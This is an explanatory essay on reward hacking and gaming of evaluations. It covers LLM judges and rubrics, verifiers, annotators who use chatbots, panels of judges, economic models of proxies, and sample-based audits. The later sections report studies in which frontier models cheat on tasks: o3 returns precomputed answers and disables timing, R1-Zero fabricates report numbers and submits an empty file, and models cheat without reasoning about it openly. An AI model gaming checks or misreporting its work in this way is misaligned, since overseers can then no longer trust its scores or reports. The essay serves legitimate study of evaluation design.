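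This also fooled a judge not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the model, which started as the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The other two small models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on more than the judge. Instructions that warned gpt-oss-120b about the pattern did not help.

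The judges' earlier test results had not predicted these failures. On ordinary answers, the largest of the quick judges scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3, where 100 is perfect. But those tests didn't include the strange answers that a model finds after a thousand steps of search. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family re-marks answers during training, which is a common safeguard. It would have caught the first failure in Liu and colleagues' experiment but missed the second, because gpt-oss-120b was itself the stronger judge.

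*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a much simpler failure, in which a training run collapsed because the judge accepted answers with no content, such as an opening phrase or a punctuation mark. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. Training can reinforce an empty answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two frequencies. If 4 per cent of the 256 answers in a training step are one kind of empty answer, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, about six earn a reward.

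Gaming took hold in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, and in all 12 it began with the kind of answer that had the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training data because it almost never produced them unprompted. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of which trick takes hold first than of how often gaming occurs. Gaming happened only on hard problems, where an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to receive any reward.

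Developers often give the judge a marking scheme, or rubric, hoping to make it harder to fool. The usual method adds up the points for each criterion, so easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. For example, a medical answer that misses the diagnosis, worth three points, can recover them with three pieces of general advice worth one point each.

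In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's progress under a rubric is real. At regular intervals, they found the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Many of the errors were ones a tired human marker might make, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements.

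Even the stronger judge did not solve the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise. In real training runs, a judge can have several such flaws at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge so that they could see when a model began to exploit each one.

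A checking program that doesn't use a language model has no preferences to exploit, but it can still check the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve puzzles by finding the rule for which trains go east, for example that trains with a red car do. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a program that checked only whether each train had the right label accepted the list.

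Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with this check and the other with a version that first renamed all the trains, so that an answer that just listed names would fail. With the first check, a gap between apparent and real success opened after about 250 steps and reached roughly 3.5 points out of 10. With the second, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the first check caused the gaming, and it is a rare case in which a simple change removed it. Maths teachers do something similar when they change the numbers in a familiar problem.

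### Annotators who submit AI answers

Paid annotators can also bring gaming directly into training when they rate answers for a reward model. The goal is a considered human judgement, and the proxy is the submitted rating. An annotator can paste the answers into a chatbot and submit its rating as his own. The reward model then learns the chatbot's preferences, and the next language model learns to satisfy them. If the developer also uses these ratings to test an LLM judge, the judge will appear to agree with humans more than it does, because some of the ratings came from a language model.

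Public evidence shows that this happens, but not how often. Futurism relays a Wall Street Journal report on Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training. A spokeswoman said that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs, even though they have to install time-tracking software. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers who collect data from online workers, asking what they did with answers they suspected came from a language model and whether they used AI to fill in the survey itself.

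Agreement between annotators, a standard check on quality, may not expose workers who secretly use a chatbot. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the researchers disabled copy and paste and added bot checks for online workers. Language models agreed with other human coders more than these workers did. On that task, a worker who secretly used a chatbot would probably have looked more reliable than an honest one.

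An annotator who uses a chatbot might even give better ratings, but the developer loses the independence between annotators. Annotators who use the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, so fewer of those mistakes cancel out than when tired annotators each make their own.

### Adding more judges

The same problem limits the usual remedy for an unreliable judge, which is to average the scores of several. Suppose that every judge's error has the same variance, a measure of how widely errors scatter, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation c. With k judges, the error variance of the average, as a fraction of one judge's, is

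c + (1 − c)/k.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, which comes from mistakes that judges make separately. The first term comes from mistakes they share. At c = 0.5, the average of ten judges has 0.5 + 0.05, or 55 per cent, of one judge's error variance, and the average of a hundred has 50.5 per cent. Dividing one by this fraction gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance, which is 1.8 for the panel of ten.

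Three papers measure the correlation: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), and *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product data for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Error variance left | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 46% | 2.2 |
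| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: one GPT, one Claude and one Grok model | 3 | 0.56 | 71% | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 39% | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. On a second set of sentences, the best single judge got 84.2 per cent right and the panel got 77.7 per cent. Human annotators also share errors, but to a lesser extent. Kohli estimates that their combined votes are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

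Choosing judges from different companies may or may not help. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. Independence is also of limited use if the extra judges are often wrong. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the mixed panel chose the better answer 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three-model panel in the table.

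The formula is probably too optimistic for training. It describes errors on ordinary answers, but training searches for high-scoring answers, including those that every judge overrates. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the judges share on every answer, such as the AI paper reviewers' generous marks. A larger panel removes the reward for tricks that work on only one judge, but the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment worked on several.

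### Auditing claims

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that a journal could ask a language model to check particular claims instead of asking it how good a paper is. If a paper reports a gain of 0.5 per cent on an image-recognition benchmark, an AI system that imitates reviewers might praise the novelty and ask for another citation. One that checks claims would rerun the code with different random starting points and report whether the gain survives. Reviewers could inspect the record of the runs, and rewording the abstract would not change the result.

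You and colleagues support this with a simple model. Let q be the weight that a score gives to verified evidence, with the rest going to a general impression. Let r be the variance of the errors in that impression divided by the variance in the papers' true quality. The correlation between score and quality is then

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)² r).

If r is 4, the correlation is 0.45 with no verification and 0.71 with q at one half. The second figure assumes that every score is half verified. If a journal instead fully checks half its papers and judges the others on impression alone, the correlation is only 0.58, because 1 − q is no longer squared. Verification raises the correlation in both cases. In the model, authors also put less effort into sound research as verification becomes rarer, and may put in none if polishing is rewarded enough.

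There is some evidence that AI can do useful work of this kind. Baumann and colleagues cite a trial at the AAAI conference in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. But the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Baumann and colleagues report false-positive rates of up to 35 per cent for tools that look for mistakes in papers. Somebody has to check each false alarm, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

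Authors can also game an audit. At NeurIPS in 2024, an AI assistant checked whether papers complied with the conference's checklist, and authors could satisfy it with invented justifications. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, expects authors to game any automated check that affects which papers get attention. She is less worried about checks for basic integrity problems, such as nonexistent citations or missing data, than about using statistical significance or robustness tests as signs of good science. If journals reward papers for passing such tests, authors will do more work that passes them and less theory or exploratory research, even if nobody cheats.

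Her objection is strongest where a check replaces a judgement of the whole paper. A program can verify that the code produces the number reported in the abstract, but the editor still has to decide whether the result matters.

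## Estimating how much gaming an evaluation will cause

Economists have long shared Hullman's worry that people will neglect whatever an evaluation doesn't reward. Mathematical models of this process can indicate when the loss will be small and when it will be ruinous, but they rarely give a trustworthy figure for a particular evaluation. To get one, somebody has to check a sample of the work by a better method.

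### Why effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximize pay minus the worker's cost of effort. The employer anticipates this choice when setting the bonus.

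With a single task, a bigger bonus simply buys more work. With two, the result depends on how one task affects the cost of the other. If test drills leave a teacher too tired to lead a good discussion, a bonus for test scores takes effort away from discussion. If preparing drills also makes discussions easier to prepare, the bonus helps both. When the test measures basic skills exactly and nothing measures thinking skills, the best bonus rate is

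α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The fraction comes from the teacher's costs and equals the effort on thinking skills lost for each unit of effort the bonus adds to basic skills. Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth 3 to the school and an hour on thinking skills is worth 5. If each extra hour on basic skills takes 24 minutes from thinking skills, the fraction is 0.4 and the best bonus is 3 − 5 × 0.4, or 1 per hour. If it takes 48 minutes, the formula gives −1, and any bonus for test scores does harm.

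Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder whose client cares about something essential that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. If the builder can switch effort freely between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the client could easily measure whether the job finished on time. Some employers seem to behave this way. When individual sales were hard to measure, makers of electronic components tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus.

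Reinforcement learning has no good equivalent of a fixed wage. A builder on fixed pay will still do some work, and will divide it among tasks as the client asks, but a model that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing from that reward. A developer who stops rewarding an imperfect measure loses whatever the model would have learned from that measure, so whether to stop depends partly on how much harm the measure does.

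### Substance and polish: a worked example

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. Quality has many dimensions, the evaluation scores only some of them, and the model has limited effort, such as computing time, to divide among them. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but by less and less. The model behaves as if each dimension had an effective weight:

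- for a scored dimension, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unscored dimension, (1 − λ)w

Here w is the true weight, or how much the evaluator cares about the dimension, and r is the weight the score gives it. λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score rather than the goal drives behaviour. A student with λ = 0 would do the same work if nobody marked it, while one with λ close to 1 cares almost only about the mark.

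Every dimension keeps a share 1 − λ of its true weight, but the scored ones also get λr. This makes the scored dimensions relatively more attractive, and because effort is limited, some of it must shift to them from the unscored dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that an unscored dimension never gets more effort than it should, and that the true value of the work is always below the best possible.

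Consider an author who divides 100 units of effort between substance and polish. Substance has a true weight of 0.95 and polish 0.05, but the journal's score reflects only polish, with r = 1. The output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5, the effective weights are

- substance: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- polish: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

If output grows with the square root of effort, the author does best to divide effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, about 45 to 55. The true value is then 0.95 × √45 + 0.05 × √55 = 6.74. An author who ignored the score would spend almost all their effort on substance and reach a true value of 9.51.

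Suppose AI triples the output from each unit of effort spent on polish. This effectively triples the weight of polish, and the split becomes 8 to 92. The score almost quadruples, while the true value falls by more than a third. If AI triples the output of both kinds of effort, the split doesn't change, and the score and the true value both triple.

| Situation | Effort on substance | Effort on polish | Score | True value |
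|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author ignores the score (λ = 0) | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.51 |
| λ = 0.5, no AI | 45 | 55 | 7.4 | 6.74 |
| AI triples polish only | 8 | 92 | 28.7 | 4.18 |
| AI triples both | 45 | 55 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| AI triples substance only | 88 | 12 | 3.5 | 26.9 |

The result depends on which kind of work AI makes easier relative to the other. A journal whose scores rose from 7.4 to more than 20 could not tell from the scores alone whether its papers had become much better or much worse. In the last row, the score falls by half while the true value quadruples.

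The example assumes that more polish always earns more credit, but many evaluations have a pass mark instead. If the journal requires a polish of 7.4 and gives no credit beyond that, an author with AI can reach it with about 6 units of effort and put the other 94 into substance. The true value rises to 9.6, well above its level before AI. The chemist who used a chatbot to tidy her English is in this position. But if the journal accepts a fixed number of papers and everyone's prose improves, the pass mark will rise, and the author has to keep polishing. In AI training, a test that code either passes or fails is like the fixed pass mark, whereas a reward model usually gives more reward for more of whatever it scores highly.

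The result also depends heavily on λ. The true value the author produces falls from 9.45 when λ is 0.1 to 1.49 when it is 0.9. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. This makes sense for a student, who may write differently when an essay doesn't count. It could fail badly for a trained model, because training has already shaped its habits. The boat in CoastRunners would probably keep circling in the lagoon if someone switched off the points after training, and the comparison would give a λ near 0 for a program that had learned only from points. Comparing the same model before and after training would be more informative.

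Unlike employers, developers can inspect the reward, so they can estimate r before training starts by measuring how a reward model's output responds to small changes in an answer. Wang and Huang divide each effective weight by the true weight to get a distortion index, which in the example is 0.5 for substance and 10.5 for polish. A dimension with a higher index gets more effort only in special cases, such as when all the true weights are equal, though Wang and Huang state this without that limit. If r were 0.2, polish would still have five times the index of substance but would get only 6 per cent of the effort. The index is more useful for finding where effort exceeds its ideal level, which is 0.3 per cent for polish.

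Wang and Huang also predict that gaming will get worse as models gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the pairs. But the loss depends on how much the unscored dimensions matter rather than their number, so a hundred unchecked interactions may do less damage than one neglected dimension with a weight of 0.95.

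### When a proxy cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an evaluator can find a proxy that is simpler than the goal but still safe to maximise. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders. Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and a policy that scores higher on the proxy is never worse according to the goal.

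Imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because a plan that earns more reward never leaves the owner worse off than one that earns less.

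This safety no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic six times in ten and does nothing else, while another cleans it five times in ten and always cleans the kitchen. The reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom favours the first policy, but the owner would much prefer the second.

The main theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the reward depends on the current state and action. The set of available policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that the probabilities can vary a little in every direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal is indifferent between all of them. This still holds if the robot is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic,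 because those sets contain open sets too.

This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function is like a flat slope over the space of policies. Unless two slopes face the same way, some direction goes up one and down the other. A finite list of policies may not include any in that direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list whose policies don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal.

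Language models sample their words from probabilities that can vary almost continuously, so in practice we should expect every proxy for them to be hackable. A hackable proxy can still be useful, because one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make it hackable, even if the two are almost equally good and training would never move from one to the other. The definition also counts excellent policies with a low proxy score, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

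*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the standard too restrictive and proposes another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, under this proposal, the proxy must correlate with the goal under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy does. An evaluator wants to know whether the incentive leaves her worse off than she was without it, and this definition comes closer to answering that.

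Even a strong correlation does not rule that out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88 and the average quality is 0.74. A model that always gave the answer with the highest reward would have a quality of 0.4.

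Whether the model gets there depends on how it searches. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified form of reinforcement learning. When learning about one answer has no effect on the others, the push that training gives an answer is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. In the table, the good answer at first gets about 19 times as much push as the exploit, so early training would improve quality. Generating a hundred answers and keeping the one with the highest reward would instead select the exploit 87 per cent of the time. The paper proves that errors on sufficiently rare answers have almost no effect on training, but the longer the training, the rarer the answers have to be.

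They also show that training on a proxy that departs from the goal sometimes works better than training on the goal itself. If a model often gives mediocre answers and rarely gives excellent ones, accurate rewards can keep it stuck on the mediocre ones for a long time. Rewarding the mediocre answers less than they deserve can push it towards the excellent ones sooner.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

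*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models optimisation that continues as far as it can. In the model, the world has several valuable features, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce that feature further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the author example, where the author would put all 100 units into polish and produce a true value of 0.5.

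The damage from losing every unscored feature depends on how much those features were worth and on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with a world whose value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 if the world started with 3 of each, but a gain of 0.25 if it started with 2 of each.

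Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm. Put loosely, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or very bad. Neth objects that the harm follows only if some feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, and it may not be able to. He also objects that the condition excludes any case with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly do harm in such cases.

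Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than we are now. Neth's example is a university department that uses the number of publications as its proxy. Publishing more papers might make up for each being slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

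Evaluators can use this condition without any mathematics. For each unscored feature, they can ask whether they would prefer the present situation to one with the highest possible score but none of that feature. A teacher would certainly answer yes for learning, but probably not for neat handwriting. If the answer is yes for any feature, evaluators have a reason to stop short of maximising the score.

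Neth also compares the harm with the burden of avoiding it. In his example, the best balance of happiness and beauty gives a total of 6.64, and maximising happiness alone loses about 2.4 of that. Measuring beauty as well is worthwhile if it lowers the total by less than 2.4; if it lowers it by more, the flawed proxy is the better choice, at least for a world that starts with 2 of each. These results concern the long run, and the model doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Real optimisers often stop much earlier, and a flawed proxy can do good when the optimiser's abilities are limited, a point that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) develops.

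### What the models leave out

Wang and Huang's model covers a single period, in which the worker already knows how effort turns into score. Authors and AI models mostly learn this by trial and error. They may settle for a mediocre strategy because they never find a better one, so an evaluation with a serious flaw can work well for years. It may then fail quickly once somebody finds a way to exploit the flaw and others copy it.

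The model also treats λ as fixed, although experience can change it. A student who sees her classmates copy their homework without consequences may start to care less about doing her own. Anthropic's experiment, in which an AI model that had learned milder forms of gaming went on to alter its own reward, suggests that training can have a similar effect. In the author's example, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the true value from 6.74 to 1.49 under the same evaluation.

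The most serious omission is the discovery of new exploits. To calculate a distortion index, the developer has to list the dimensions of quality in advance. Nobody would have thought to include "does not cite an invented policy against the request" before Liu and colleagues' model learned to cite such policies. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will put some effort into making their work harder to evaluate, which would reduce the number of dimensions the score really covers. They have not proved this, and their main results assume the evaluation stays fixed.

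### Measuring the gap on a sample

An evaluator can measure the gap instead of predicting it. They score everything with the low-effort measure and a random sample with a trusted, high-effort one, then compare the two on that sample.

METR did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check the results. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Because human judgement is noisy, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided all approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34 per cent would get 50 per cent.

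After this adjustment, the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points, but about 11 of those points came from the reviewers' own strictness rather than from the tests. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

A gap of this kind can exist without gaming. The tests may miss things that the agents are bad at. The agents also had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents couldn't have done better. To estimate gaming, the evaluator has to measure the gap before and after people or models have a reason to raise the score, and see how much it has grown.

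If the cheap score comes from an LLM judge, the sample can also correct the judge's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways to do this. The simplest is

estimate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's mark − expert's mark) on the sample,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The second term is the average proxy gap from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* with its sign reversed.

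Suppose a judge passes 70 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge both mark another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The judge passes 140 of these and the experts pass 110, so the judge is too generous by 15 points, and the corrected pass rate is 55 per cent. The variance of this estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m,

where p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, m is the size of the sample, d is the share of the sample on which judge and experts disagree, and b is the judge's average excess. If they disagree on 38 of the 200, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The experts' 200 marks alone would have given 3.5, so the 10,000 cheap marks were worth only about 88 more expert marks. Chen and colleagues also show how to give the judge's marks less weight when they are less reliable, which in this case brings the error down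 to 2.7.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits LLM judges against workers' ratings, has a similar result. Calibrating the judges on human ratings removed their bias, but their scores added little precision to an estimate based on the human ratings alone. Evaluators who use a cheap LLM judge therefore still need a decent number of expert marks.

Changes in the gap are harder to measure than the gap itself. In the example, the gap of 15 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 21. If a similar sample before training had shown a gap of 5 points, the best estimate of growth would be 10 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many expert marks in both samples. A sample of 200 answers also has a 13 per cent chance of missing an exploit that occurs in one answer in a hundred.

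The sample must be random and must come from the same period as the work being scored. In the table of three answers, a sample taken before training would make the reward look excellent, because the exploit is rare at that point. The same can happen with people. An editor who checked in 2022 would have found that complex prose went with good research, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite in AI-assisted papers soon afterwards.

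*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose developers ran this check both before and after training, on 84 held-out cases. After training, the model's reward was higher, but its answers were correct no more often. They were longer, contained more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. A short calculation could have predicted the lack of conclusions, because the reward depended on surface features and included no penalty for avoiding an answer.

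## How far people who game evaluations resemble models in training

An evaluator can measure the gap between proxy and goal without knowing whether students, authors or a trained model produced it. To close the gap, she needs to know which of them did, because a warning works only if its target can understand it, and the threat of a bad reputation works only if the target would suffer the consequences. Some researchers think people and models game measures through the same process, which would mean that many defences against one would also work against the other. Others think people behave as well as they do largely because of norms and penalties that models lack.

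### The case for one mechanism

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that the likeness is more than an analogy. They claim that wherever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect measure of a goal, pressure arises that makes the measure a worse guide to the goal. They call the result *proxy failure*, look for it in brains, markets and evolution, and add that it is often only partial.

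Gaming a measure doesn't require understanding it. When the French administration of colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats and accepted tails as proof, people deliberately cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. A peacock can game a measure without knowing it. If peahens choose mates by their tails because a fine tail tends to go with good health, any inherited trait that produces a finer tail will spread, whether or not the bird is healthier.

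If this view is right, improving the measure or weakening the pressure should work on both the student with the chatbot and the boat in CoastRunners, because neither defence depends on intent.

*Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024), a commentary on the article, objects that the theory leaves out deliberate misunderstanding. A folk-tale genie grants a wish literally, knowing the wisher meant something else. A child does the same when his father asks for three more bites and he takes three crumbs. The father can appeal to what the child already understands, which wouldn't work on a peacock. A theory that covers both cases may therefore predict the gap correctly but be a poor guide to closing it.

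Publishing also involves several proxies, unlike most training runs. Authors need papers, journals need citations, and each can help raise the other's count. Paper mills make money from both. In a typical training run, one model is trained on one reward, so a designer who fixes that reward does not have to contend with others who benefit from keeping it broken.

### Contracts with gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward to an employment contract. No contract covers everything, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, extra clauses take time to draft, and a court cannot enforce a clause about something nobody can verify. Designers of rewards face much the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard faulty rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

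People still manage to work under incomplete contracts. Suppose a worker earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. A robot with the same reward per box would knock the vase over. The worker walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that her employer or a court would read a duty of care into the contract. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad name with other employers or feel ashamed.

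Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. For a robot carrying boxes, a fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough. Breaking a vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients considered the vase sacred.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the argument to language models. They note that training text contains many signals about human norms. Unlike the robot, which has no notion of what a vase is worth, a chatbot can explain at length why one should not break it. The worker takes care because she knows the unwritten rule and has something to lose by ignoring it. Language models now have much of that knowledge, but the evidence on whether they have something to lose is less encouraging.

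### Intention and selection

The obvious way to separate the two kinds of gaming is to say that people intend it and training selects it. But institutions can also select bad methods, even when everyone in them is honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how with a simulated community of 100 laboratories. Each lab has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and puts a certain effort, e, into rigour. Its chance of "finding" an effect that isn't there is

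α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e).

More effort means fewer false findings, but also fewer studies. Labs gain credit mainly by publishing positive results. Occasionally an old lab closes, and a new one copies a successful lab's methods with small random changes.

The labs start with statistical power of 0.8 and effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 0.05. If effort fell to its minimum of 1 and power stayed the same, that rate would be 0.67. When only one hypothesis in ten is true, 88 per cent of positive results would then be false, up from 36 per cent at the start. Effort does decline in the simulation, although no scientist cheats or tries to save effort, because careless labs publish more and so have more imitators. Replication studies slow the decline but don't stop it.

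Reinforcement learning has the same elements, with a model's attempts in place of the labs' methods and reward in place of publications. The simulation shows that bad science can arise without dishonesty, but not how much of the bad science in real journals comes from the process it simulates.

Some models now resemble people who game evaluations deliberately. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems found exploits by trying things at random, whereas recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then take several steps towards a high score. Selection and planning can also work together, since training may favour a general habit of planning how to satisfy the grader. It is therefore more useful to distinguish planned gaming from gaming produced by selection than to distinguish people from models, because both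 kinds occur in both groups.

### What models do when they could cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of reward hacking that did not come from misunderstanding the user. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so a model's grasp of what people want seems to vary from task to task.

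METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores. It knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models do. The models also cheated rarely on most tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but on one task it eventually cheated in every run. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. METR concedes that without those options they might have behaved more like the models. Still, few other tests have given people and models the same temptation to cheat, and a difference in understanding would not explain this result.

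Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the source of the earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that offered shortcuts. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3, and from zero on the standard tasks to between 1 and 2 per cent for two Claude models. The two Claude increases are too small to mean much individually, but the overall pattern resembles students cutting corners when they are set too much homework.

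Among models that show their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit rationale. Most of these rationales present the shortcut as common sense, so the figure does not measure how often the models knew they were cheating. People also find respectable reasons for what they want to do. In one case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model, and found that the checking script tested only for three numbers in a report and a file with the right name. It made up plausible numbers and supplied an empty file, reasoning that time was short and a valid submission mattered most.

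In other tests, models reasoned less openly about cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) quotes its finding that models "often did not reason about it" in their written reasoning. When the testers asked afterwards, models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An evaluator who searches the written reasoning for signs that a model thinks it is doing wrong will therefore miss many cases.

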